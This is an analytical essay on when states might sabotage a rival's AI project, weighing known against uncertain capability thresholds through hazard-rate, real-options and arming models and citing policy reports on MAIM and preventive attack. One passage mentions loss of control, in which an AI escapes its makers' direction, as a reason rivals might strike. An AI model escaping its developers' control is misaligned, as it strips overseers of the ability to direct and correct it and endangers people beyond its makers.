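# Timing sabotage when the decisive AI capability threshold is uncertain or absent

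## How a known decisive threshold sets the time to attack

States have long tried to slow one another's weapons programmes through theft, sabotage and, occasionally, bombing. International security analysts now ask whether governments would do the same to a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project, and when. Timing matters because an attack uses resources and endangers the side that makes it. It can also come too early, against a project that posed no threat, or too late, after the project has succeeded. The *attacker* is the side considering sabotage, even if it never acts, and the *target* is the side whose project is at risk. Either may be a state or a firm, though most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China.

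The reasoning does not depend on which country leads and which attacks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper assumes that the US leads and China attacks, but treats this as a simplification because the roles could reverse, and Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason to attack than China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report with lead author Jacob Stokes, considers American action against a Chinese project.

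### What a decisive threshold would be

A *decisive threshold* is a level of AI capability that would give its first holder an advantage rivals could not undo. A lead that a rival can close in a year by spending, copying or spying is not decisive. Economists at RAND, an American research organisation, make the same distinction in asking when early leads become durable economic dominance and when they bring only temporary gains.

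The usual candidate for a decisive threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which CNAS defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. This definition covers what a system can do, but a threshold is decisive because of what happens to the balance of power when one side has the system first. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to put it to work on valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and could fail to convert it into power.

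According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief spread through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got there first a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. Together, these ideas describe a decisive threshold that is near, sharp and final. Any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right. For instance, if AGI is near but arrives by degrees, there may be no moment at which anyone is first.

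A rival might consider attacking before the threshold is crossed because it fears how AGI would shift power. CNAS lists several ways this could happen, including faster economic growth, control over the global information environment and new military capabilities. Economic growth alone is a weak reason for urgency, because a rival usually has years to respond to it. Military capability is a stronger reason, because a state whose AI could cripple a rival's defences could perhaps also stop that rival from ever catching up, making its own lead permanent. CNAS also lists loss of control, in which the AI escapes its makers' direction. That danger would give a rival a motive to attack even if it trusted the target's intentions, since the harm would spread beyond the target's borders.

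Fear of this kind can lead to a *preventive attack*, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, or a *preemptive attack*, which an attacker launches because it believes the rival is about to strike. Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the textbook preemptive case, though historians dispute how near an Egyptian attack was. The Bush administration defended the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as preemption, but the invasion fits the preventive definition better because no Iraqi attack was imminent. For AI, preemption has to include an attack on a target that is about to cross the decisive threshold. If the crossing cannot be undone, the attacker faces the same now-or-never choice as a state with enemy troops at its border.

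### Kinds of sabotage

Sabotage ranges from interference the target may never notice to open bombardment. Two terms cover most of the range. *Low-level disruption* consists of repeated small acts, each deniable or too minor to start a war. A *disabling attack* is a single large cyber or physical attack meant to stop a project. The table gives a rough ordering, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI projects.

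| Kind of sabotage | Cost and danger to the attacker | Visibility | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level disruption | Small for each act, but it mounts with repetition | Low; the target may blame ordinary faults | Short; it fades when the acts stop |
| Disabling attack by cyber or covert means | Moderate to high; retaliation is possible | The damage is plain, the culprit often is not | Depends on what the target must rebuild |
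| Disabling attack with missiles or bombs | Highest; it risks open war | Complete | Longest for buildings and equipment, short for knowledge |

Options further down the table are both more visible and more costly, because an attack that everyone can see and attribute puts pressure on the target to respond. Stokes ranks the options in the same order, judging by the passages in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he puts missiles and bombs last because they carry the greatest risk of escalation. His judgment about cyberattacks is the less secure of the two, because a cyberattack that ended a rival's bid for a decisive advantage would do far more harm than the intrusions that states now tolerate, and the target might respond to that harm whatever the means.

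An attack's lasting effect, measured by its *setback*, or how long it delays the target's project, does not follow the same order as neatly. An open strike can wreck a building but leave the project's staff, methods and stored copies intact, while a covert attack on something slow to replace could delay the project longer.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems train and run, have already been disabled by both cyberattacks and physical strikes. War on the Rocks cites a Kyiv Independent report that Ukrainian hackers took down a Russian data centre in April 2024 and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, disrupting aerospace, oil and gas, telecommunications and the military. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, causing structural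 damage and cutting power, and that fire-suppression systems added water damage. These episodes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are poor evidence of what an attacker would risk in peacetime, since both took place during wars. They also don't show how far an attack would set back a leading AI project, since neither targeted one.

An attacker would face much more serious consequences for a strike on the home soil of a great power. Most American and Chinese data centres are inside national borders, which, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, gives them some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Because the consequences would be so serious, it is worth calculating when to attack.

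### Waiting for the last useful moment

In the simplest case, everyone knows that the target will cross a decisive threshold in month 24. A disabling attack needs three months to take effect, so it must be launched by month 21 to work. The attack costs the attacker the same amount, *C*, whenever it is launched.

An attack today and an attack in month 21 both prevent the crossing in month 24. The difference is in what the attacker pays. An attack today costs *C*, now and for certain. An attack in month 21 costs *C* only if the danger is still there. In the meantime the target might run out of money, change its government, hit a technical wall or sign an agreement that the attacker can verify, and the attacker might catch up by its own efforts. Let *q* be the chance in each month that the danger passes in one of these ways. The expected cost of planning to attack in month *t* is then

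$$C\,(1-q)^t \quad \text{for } t \le 21.$$

This number falls with every month of waiting. If *q* is 2%, the danger lasts to month 21 with probability 0.98²¹, or about 0.65. The expected loss from the late attack is therefore about two thirds of the loss from attacking today, and about one time in three the attacker never has to attack. An attacker who also prefers later losses to earlier ones gains a little more by waiting. Waiting past month 21 removes the advantage, because an attack can no longer stop the crossing. The best date to attack is therefore the crossing date minus the time the attack needs.

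That rule sets the time of an attack, but whether to attack at all depends on the setback and on *V*, the loss the attacker would suffer from the crossing. An attack that ended the project for good would be worth making in month 21 unless *C* nearly equalled or exceeded *V*. Few attacks would do that. If the attack instead delays the crossing by twelve months, to month 36, it helps only if the danger passes during the delay, and at 2% a month the chance of that is a little over one in five. An attacker able to strike only once should then hold back unless *C* is below about a fifth of *V*. The timing rule still holds, because with a fixed twelve-month setback an attack today would also move the crossing to month 36, and the attacker would incur *C* 21 months earlier for the same delay.

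The best date to attack depends on the assumption that the setback is fixed. If the target is still waiting for scarce equipment, an early attack might delay it more than a late one, which would make the best date earlier. If an attack destroys accumulated work, a later attack delays the target more, which further strengthens the argument for waiting.

Other complications also favor an earlier date. An attack may fail, and a careful attacker will want time for another try. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, a first attempt in month 18 and a second in month 21 together succeed with probability 0.91, provided that the first failure does not put the target on guard (it probably would). *Persistence* is the chance that a means of attack still works in the next period if left unused, and *stealth* is the chance that it still works after use. Low persistence is a reason to strike before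 the means is lost. The target can also work out month 21 by the same subtraction and will guard its project most closely around then, which gives the attacker a reason to attack at another time.

These complications don't overturn the benchmark, because each shifts the attack by some number of months from a date that both sides can work out. Knowing that date also leaves 21 months for negotiation, in which the attacker can say exactly when it will stop waiting and the target can see what it would gain from a pause. A known threshold also turns a preventive attack into a preemptive one, because a state that fears a stronger rival two years from now does best to wait until the threat is imminent.

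### "When and how" the United States might intervene

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on August 27, 2026, urges American policymakers to run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report assumes, but does not predict, a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and it describes its method as informed speculation. TechRadar nevertheless took Stokes to mean that AGI is inevitable. The options Stokes wants the government to study include espionage, sabotage and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.

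The reaction in China was angry. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. According to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*, the paper's former editor Hu Xijin wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate, including against targets on American soil. Hu was not speaking for the government.

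An exercise on when to attack needs a date or a signal, and CNAS gives reasons to doubt that there will be one. Stokes divides the future into phases in which both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it alone, and finally both have it. The benchmark attacker would act late in the cusp phase. But CNAS warns that the phases might blur if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable", and it recommends that the US develop better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also doubts that AGI guides China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's, so there may be no crossing date for China.

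### Two ways to lose the date

"Not observable" and "not discrete" are different troubles, and they break the benchmark in different places.

In the first case a decisive threshold exists, but nobody knows where it lies or how close any project is to it. The natural measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance that the target crosses the threshold in the next period, given that it has not crossed yet. When everyone knows the date, the hazard rate is zero in every month up to the 23rd and then jumps to one. Suppose instead that the crossing is equally likely to fall in any of the next 48 months. The average date barely changes, to month 24.5, but the hazard rate is about 2% in the first month and reaches 4% by month 24. An attacker who sticks to month 21 will be too late in 23 cases out of 48. Attacking earlier raises the risk of a *mistaken attack*, an attack on a project that was not close to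 a decisive threshold. If "close" means within six months, an attacker who strikes today will make this mistake in 42 cases out of 48. An attacker who does not know the date must therefore choose between the risk of attacking too late and the risk of attacking by mistake. The expert papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks lie in this ambiguous period before AGI.

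In the second case there is no threshold. The target's systems improve gradually, each improvement gives it somewhat more economic and military strength, and its advantage never becomes impossible to undo. The attacker therefore has no threshold date to count back from, as it did in the calculation that gave month 21. An attack is always of some use, because there is always further gain to delay, but it is never urgent, because no single month matters much more than the one before. How much disruption to apply, for how long, and at what risk matter as much as when to attack. A government can still announce a *red line*, an act or capability that it says will bring a response, but when progress is gradual it has to choose the point itself, and the target has every reason to stop just short of it or dispute where it is.

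An attacker may not know whether a decisive threshold exists. From outside, a project approaching a hidden threshold could show the same steady gains as a project with no threshold, until the month the first project crosses it.

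## The case that uncertainty brings early and mistaken attacks

If nobody knows when the target will cross the threshold, each month of waiting carries some chance that it will do so before anyone acts. Even if that chance is small, the loss could be so large that the attacker does best to strike early, against a project that may be nowhere near the threshold.

### A rule for attacking when the date is unknown

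A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong the pressure can be. Suppose that an attack costs the attacker $C$ and ends the danger for good, while a crossing costs it $L$ (the loss called *V* in the earlier example). The attacker weighs a cost next period at $\delta$ times the same cost now, where $\delta$ is slightly below one, because it prefers later losses and because the danger may pass by itself. The hazard rate for the coming period is $h$.

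An attacker that strikes now pays $C$. If it plans to wait one period and then strike, it loses $L$ with probability $h$, because the target crosses first. Otherwise it pays for the attack a period later, at a present cost of $\delta C$. Attacking now is cheaper if

$$C < hL + (1-h)\,\delta C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad h > \frac{(1-\delta)\,C}{L-\delta C}.$$

With $L = 100$, $C = 20$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 1/81, so the attacker should strike if the hazard rate is above about 1.2% per period. This rate is low because waiting one period saves only 1, by lowering the cost of the attack from 20 to 19. If the target crosses in the meantime, the attacker loses 100 instead of 19, which is 81 more. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing is below 1 in 81.

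Few beliefs about AI progress would put the odds of a crossing that low. If a crossing is equally likely in any of the next ten periods, the hazard rate starts at 10% and rises from there, so the attacker strikes immediately. If "close" means within two periods, the attack is mistaken in eight cases out of ten. In the earlier 48-month example, the hazard rate is about 2% in the first month, which is also high enough to trigger an attack. In both examples, an attacker that knew the date would have waited until shortly before the crossing.

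A more patient attacker is more aggressive because it gains less by postponing the cost. Raising $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the bar to about 0.25%.

The rule compares an attack now with an attack one period later, which is enough as long as the hazard rate stays level or rises. It can mislead if the hazard rate may fall, for instance because there may be no threshold. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a one in five chance that a threshold exists, and that the crossing would then be equally likely in any of ten periods. The hazard rate in the first period is 2%, which is above the bar. But if the attacker never strikes, its expected loss is about 16, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking, so it should not attack. With these numbers, an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks the chance that a threshold exists is at least about one in four.

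### When the target chooses whether to arm

The hazard rule treats the target's progress as given, but a real target decides whether to pursue a dangerous capability and can weigh the risk of attack. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro let both sides choose in *Known Unknowns* (2016), a model of hidden arming first published in 2014.

In the model, two states divide something of value in each of two rounds. The target first decides in secret whether to pay $k$ for weapons that will make it stronger in the second round. The attacker then receives a signal that reveals arming with probability $p$ and never gives a false alarm. Next, the attacker either goes to war, which stops the weapons from ever being useful, or offers the target a share. A target that has armed and escaped attack can demand a larger share in the second round.

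The signal never gives a false alarm, so an attacker that sees evidence of arming can be certain the target is arming. If it sees nothing, it cannot tell whether the target is innocent or has hidden its work.

Let $G$ be the discounted gain that the target would get from arming, which is also the attacker's loss. Let $W$ be the value that a war would destroy. Peace holds under any one of three conditions:

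- $G \le k$. Arming costs the target more than it gains, so it does not arm.
- $G \le W$. War would cost the attacker more than the shift in power, so the target can arm without being attacked.
- $(1-p)\,G \le k$. The target gains from arming only if the attacker fails to notice, and the chance of that is too small to justify the cost.

If none of these conditions holds, neither side can act predictably. An attacker would have no reason to strike a target that never armed, so the target could then arm safely, while a target that always armed would always be attacked and would waste its money. In equilibrium the target arms with probability $1/[\,p+(1-p)\,G/W\,]$, and an attacker that sees no sign of arming strikes anyway with probability $1-k/[(1-p)\,G]$. Some of these strikes hit a target that has not armed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, was a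 war of this kind.

The table applies the formulas with $G = 0.4$, $W = 0.2$ and $k = 0.1$, all as shares of the value in dispute.

| Chance of detecting secret arming | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No attacks |

In this model, better detection at first leads the target to arm more often, because an attacker that trusts its intelligence is more reassured when it sees nothing, and the target exploits this. Once detection reaches 75%, secret arming is no longer worthwhile, so the target stops arming and the attacker, knowing this, stops striking. Transparency brings peace because the target expects to be caught and attacked if it arms, so the two sides don't need to trust each other.

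Attacks with longer-lasting effects are also more likely to be mistaken. In a version of their model with many rounds, Debs and Monteiro let an attack deny the target the chance to arm for $N$ periods, which corresponds to the setback. A longer setback makes attacking more attractive, so war becomes possible where a weaker attack would not have been worthwhile. It also deters the target from arming as often. But in any period when the target can arm, an attacker that sees no sign of arming is just as likely to strike as before, because that likelihood depends on what the target would gain by arming unseen, which the setback does not change. More of its attacks therefore hit a target that has not armed.

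Suppose detection works half the time, $\delta$ is 0.9, $W$ and $k$ are both 0.2, and the shift in power is worth 0.05 in each period. If an attack sets the target back by one period, the attacker never strikes. With a setback of five periods, the attacker has about a 42% chance of striking in each period when the target can arm, and 22% of its attacks are mistaken. With a setback of ten periods, that chance falls to about 29%, but 54% of the attacks are mistaken. The chance of a mistaken attack in a period when the target can arm therefore rises from about 9% to 16%. The attacker has no reason to strike again while a setback lasts.

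The two states might try to avoid this through a bargain in which the attacker offers the target a larger share for as long as it does not arm. Debs and Monteiro find that such a bargain can fail even between very patient states, because the more the attacker must concede to keep the target from arming, the more tempting it is to strike and end the concessions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) also models the race as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium if the US and China play it only once.

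AI fits Debs and Monteiro's model imperfectly. Firms announce their AI investments but can hide how far their systems have advanced, so a mistaken attack would more probably hit a real project years from a threshold than a project that did not exist. The cost of arming also differs. A weapons programme is a net expense, but an AI project can earn money, and if its revenue covers most of its cost then $k$ is close to zero. Detection would then have to be almost certain to satisfy the third condition, and an attacker that saw nothing would nearly always strike. Peace would depend almost entirely on the second condition, that war costs more than the attacker would lose from the shift in power. False alarms in real intelligence would add mistakes that the model leaves out.

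### The long ambiguous period before AGI

In the 2025 collection that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that if hidden progress makes attacks likely, the danger should last as long as the progress stays hidden. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, rather than when AGI arrives.

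Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state arms to protect itself, others may not be able to tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Each then fears facing a stronger opponent later, and striking early can become rational. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example is better evidence that uncertainty leads to crises than that it leads to preventive attacks, because neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear programme in those years.

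She expects AI progress to be harder to assess than nuclear weapons, because it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that a state can count. Private companies also do much of the leading work, and their schedules may not match their governments' plans, so a company's decision could alarm a rival state without any government intending it.

Kreps proposes moving through the ambiguous period faster and more openly. She assumes that governments and rival firms can follow test results and the scale of training, even if the systems themselves stay secret. Tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use would help them check each other's claims. She also expects AGI to help states predict how a crisis will unfold, which would make them less likely to misread one another. She accepts that a state that opens up while its rival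 hides may be at a disadvantage, and suggests small verifiable steps instead of full disclosure.

Kreps also considers a slower and more fragmented course, in which states secretly build many systems that fall just short of AGI and fail in unpredictable ways. She thinks this would add to the ambiguity, and she sees that as a reason to adopt structured transparency quickly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks the speed of AI development is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a close race cut corners on safety and security.

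Speed and openness also affect an attacker differently. In the ten-period example, if faster development fit the same crossing into five periods, the first period's hazard rate would rise from 10% to 20%, and an attacker already inclined to strike would become more so. Faster development shortens the time during which mistakes can happen, but only if the attacker is still holding back when that time ends.

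There is a stronger case that openness would reduce mistaken attacks, since an attacker has less reason to strike a project it can see is far from the threshold. But openness would also show the attacker when a project is close, so it would know roughly when to attack. Kreps's case that a transparent race would be stable therefore depends on rivals believing that AGI will be shared, or at least survivable. If they expect a decisive threshold, openness might prevent a mistaken attack now but encourage a well-timed one later.

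### Leaders act on what they believe

The attacker's calculation depends on its leaders' estimates of the hazard rate and the loss. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that the speed of progress and the actual consequences of AGI matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe and expect about them. A government that wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

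Informed people disagree widely about the date. In the RAND collection, Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose an attacker in 2025 treats either forecast as the date of a decisive threshold, which neither writer claims, and uses the costs from the hazard rule with a period of one year. If it believes Kreps, it should wait 15 years. Now suppose it gives Brundage's forecast a one-in-eight chance, with the crossing equally likely in each of the next two years, and Kreps's forecast a seven-in-eight chance. It should then attack at once, even though it thinks the early date is quite unlikely.

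Mueller includes Japan in 1941 among the cases where strategic desperation led states into disastrous wars. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similar desperation if they expected a decisive loss in the race to AGI, but he warns against assuming that they would. China might be content to let the US reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company. Either belief would make the loss from the US reaching AGI first look smaller and an attack less attractive.

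Mueller therefore advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival is already insecure. He concedes that the US government has little influence over what is said about AGI. Companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to say that AGI will transform the balance of power, and foreign governments hear those claims too.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to identify when beliefs of this kind would lead to war. They build a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, apply it to AGI and work through three scenarios. In a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, they write that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military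 advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever is first. In the hazard rule, a decisive and lasting advantage makes $L$ large, and rapid change makes $h$ large.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Persuading leaders that AI will change the world may make an attack more likely, but staying quiet will leave them unprepared.

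Burdette and Demelash still rate the absolute probability of preventive war as low. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This second view counts against the claim that uncertainty before the threshold is the main danger, because a state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do. It might also expect AGI to protect it from retaliation, which would make attacking less risky. A state without AGI has to guess at the size of the danger, and it would be attacking a stronger opponent.

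### What the hazard rule leaves out

An attack on a nuclear-armed state could bring the attacker a loss far greater than 20, on a scale where a crossing is a loss of 100. If $C$ is 80, the hazard rate needed to justify an attack rises from 1.2% to about 17% per period. In the ten-period example, where the hazard rate starts at 10%, the attacker would wait until the fifth or sixth period, when there is a 40% to 50% chance that the target has already crossed. If a war would be at least as bad as a crossing, the attacker should never strike, however high the hazard rate.

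The loss may also be smaller than a government fears. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state planning to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike could not test the plan in advance, and the rival could respond with decoys, concealment and other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and Fearon thinks its power to coerce one would be limited. If he is right, a rival crossing the threshold would not threaten a nuclear power's survival. But a government considering an attack would be reassured only if it accepted this argument.

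The prospect of severe consequences mostly discourages large, open attacks. Mueller thinks that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because everyone can see how severe the consequences would be, while smaller acts may look safer, cheaper or easier to hide. But small acts tend to have short-lived effects, and the rule so far assumes that a single attack ends the danger for good.

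When the hazard rate is steady, the rule can also cover attacks that set the target back only temporarily. If each attack delays the target by $N$ periods and the attacker has to repeat it afterwards, the total cost of staying safe is $C/(1-\delta^N)$, which replaces $C$ in the formula. An attack that costs 20 and delays the target by ten periods is worth making only if the hazard rate is above about 5%. This minimum rises to about 28% if the delay is five periods, and if it is four, the attacker should never strike. An attack that costs 5 and delays the target by two periods has a minimum of 5%, about the same as the ten-period attack.

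A target can therefore discourage attacks by recovering quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient as part of a plan to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. In Debs and Monteiro's model, shorter setbacks would also reduce the share of attacks that are mistaken, as long as the attacker knew beforehand that the target could recover quickly.

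The rule also assumes that an attacker who waits learns only that the crossing has not happened yet. Another year might show that the target has stalled, or that its systems bring less power than the attacker feared, and attacking now gives up the chance to find out. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* accepts that uncertainty might create especially strong pressure for preventive action, but adds that leaders might avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

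## The case that uncertainty favours waiting

An attacker can postpone a strike but cannot undo one. After a strike, the target may retaliate, other governments may turn hostile, and the means of attack may never work again. Being able to wait matters most when better information about the target is coming. Economists call the ability to postpone an irreversible decision a *real option*, and it is usually worth more when the future is more uncertain. On this view, uncertainty about the threshold is a reason to wait.

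### What a coming report is worth

The hazard rule assumed that an attacker who waited one period would then strike regardless of what it had learned. Suppose instead that the attacker sees a chance $p = 30\%$ that a threshold is near, and that an intelligence report due next period will settle the question. An attack still costs $C = 20$, a crossing costs $L = 100$, and the attacker discounts next period's costs by a factor of $\delta = 0.95$. Let $h$ now be the overall chance that the target crosses this period, which cannot exceed $p$. For simplicity, assume that a target with no threshold nearby poses no danger.

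If the attacker waits, there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability $h$, the target crosses before the report arrives, and the attacker loses $L$.
- With probability $p-h$, the attacker learns that the threshold is near and still uncrossed. It then strikes, at a present cost of $\delta C$.
- With probability $1-p$, the attacker learns that no threshold is near and pays nothing.

Attacking now is cheaper only if

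$$C < hL + \delta(p-h)C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad h > \frac{C(1-\delta p)}{L-\delta C}.$$

The right-hand side is 14.3/81, or about 17.7%, compared with 1.2% without learning. A threshold is near in only 30% of cases, so for the overall chance of crossing it this period to reach 17.7%, a target near the threshold would need a 59% chance of crossing.

If a target near the threshold is equally likely to cross in any of the next six periods, $h$ is 5%, far below the bar. Attacking now means a loss of 20 and has a 70% chance of being a mistake. Waiting for the report reduces the average loss to 9.75, and the attacker strikes only a quarter of the time. Without a report, it should attack at once, because never attacking would mean a loss of about 26. The attacker should therefore be willing to give up to about 10 to get the report.

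Real intelligence is often wrong or late, and the bar falls in both cases. For the unreliable reports in the table, the attacker follows the report and loses 100 soon after a falsely reassuring one. For the late reports, the chance of a crossing is the same in each period until the report arrives.

| What the attacker expects to learn | Chance of a crossing this period above which it should attack now |
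|---|---|
| Nothing (the earlier rule) | 1.2% |
| A certain answer next period | 17.7% |
| An answer next period that is wrong 10% of the time | 14.6% |
| An answer next period that is wrong 20% of the time | 10.8% |
| An answer next period that is wrong 30% of the time | 6.0% |
| A certain answer in two periods | 9.2% |
| A certain answer in three periods | 6.4% |
| A certain answer in five periods | 4.1% |

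A fairly inaccurate report still justifies some delay. But a report that is wrong 40% of the time is worthless, because even after good news the chance that the threshold is near would be slightly more than one in five, which is enough to justify an attack. The bar for attacking then falls back to about where it was without a report. A late report can be just as useless. In the six-period example, the attacker should wait up to three periods for a certain answer, but not four.

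Models of nuclear proliferation produce similar behaviour. If the two sides cannot make a deal, the state watching a rival's weapons programme waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks, although it may be taken by surprise or attack by mistake. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a model in which the watching state must rely on estimates that do not always show how far the programme has come. The model assumes peacetime, because a state already at war could lose less by striking, which would exaggerate how often states attack.

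The calculation above also leaves out the target's choices. Gauthier's *The Risk of War* applies real options analysis to two countries that claim the same resource, whose value moves at random. One country may seize the resource first, and the other may go to war over it. Gauthier finds that both should use a mixed strategy, each acting with some probability. An attacker that always waited for its report would be easier to predict, and the target could hurry to finish before the report arrived.

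### Following fast

The expected loss from waiting is smaller if a rival's success does less harm. With a 30% chance that the threshold is near, that loss is at most 30% of $L$. If $L$ is below about 67, this is less than the loss of 20 from attacking, so the attacker should wait for its report, however likely a crossing would be if the threshold were near.

A state could bring $L$ down by planning to catch up quickly. In RAND's 2025 collection, Mueller calls this a "fast follower" strategy, and it is why he thinks China might rather copy an American AGI than sabotage it. The Americans would pay for the early experiments and dead ends, while China concentrated on stealing the results. Sabotage would undermine this plan, because it would probably lead American firms to close the security gaps that Chinese spies were using.

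Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, gives some evidence that Chinese thinking is similar. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese perceptions describe experts who see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. These experts regard the competition as gradual, and consider the application and spread of AI as important as the raw capability of the best model. This is second-hand evidence of experts' views, and the leaders who would order an attack may think differently or change their minds.

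Following fast works only if the leader's advantage is not self-reinforcing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) allows that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let a leader make its advantage decisive. If, for instance, a leader's AI improved itself faster than a follower could copy it, the follower would fall further behind each year even with excellent spies. That would amount to a decisive threshold, so a state that follows fast is betting that none exists. The state also needs enough computing power to run what it copies.

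### Riding out a rival's lead

The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose for the US is a way to keep $L$ low without relying on copying. The US would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and they want to keep American decision-makers' long-term options as wide as possible. If the US could counter whatever a rival's AGI made possible, it would have less reason to attack the project building it.

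Mueller also thinks resilience has an advantage over threats because many resilience measures pose little danger to anyone else. A spare data centre cannot be used to attack a rival, but the rival may wonder whether a capacity to counter its weapons could also support a first strike.

Mueller points out that a state pays for most protective measures in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and that an adversary can choose whichever weak point remains. Private companies also own most American AI, and they have little reason to give up efficiency for a danger they do not believe in. In the example, the US would be paying now to reduce a loss that might never come. Spending on resilience is still easier to justify than an attack at the same price, because resilience also helps against terrorists, accidents and attacks unrelated to AGI.

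### Promising not to attack

Mazarr goes further and proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the US and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each side would also gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's AI programme, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its whole society more resilient, from infrastructure and cybersecurity to disaster recovery. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest.

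Mazarr's proposal responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* and expect states to strike "rather than wait for a rival to weaponize a superintelligence against them". Mazarr thinks they have the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM would rest on the first strike itself.

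A promise not to attack conflicts with the reason for waiting, which is that the attacker can still attack after bad news. In the six-period example, an attacker that waits for the report loses 9.75 on average, while one that has bound itself never to attack loses about 26, more than it would lose by attacking at once. A binding promise makes sense only if the attacker thinks a decisive threshold is very unlikely, or if its resilience has already made the loss bearable. Mazarr relies on both conditions, and he concedes that a single profound threshold could change the position. If he were wrong about the threshold, his intelligence programme would still be worth having, but the promise might not hold.

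Mazarr accepts that the US and China trust each other too little for promises of restraint to be enough on their own, and wants to add other confidence-building measures. Supporters of deterrence object to the promises themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* treats a rival's bid for complete power as the aggression and defends the threat of sabotage as a proportionate response. If that is right, a promise of restraint would protect the aggressor. This objection would matter less if neither side was making such a bid, but a state considering sabotage would need some way to find out.

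### Limited containment as a test of intentions

A rising state's intentions are difficult to learn because a hostile state has good reason to look friendly while it is still weak. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a rising state that reveals hostile aims too early invites opposition and may never become strong, while cooperating gives it time to grow stronger. A friendly state would cooperate too, so the declining state learns little from seeing cooperation.

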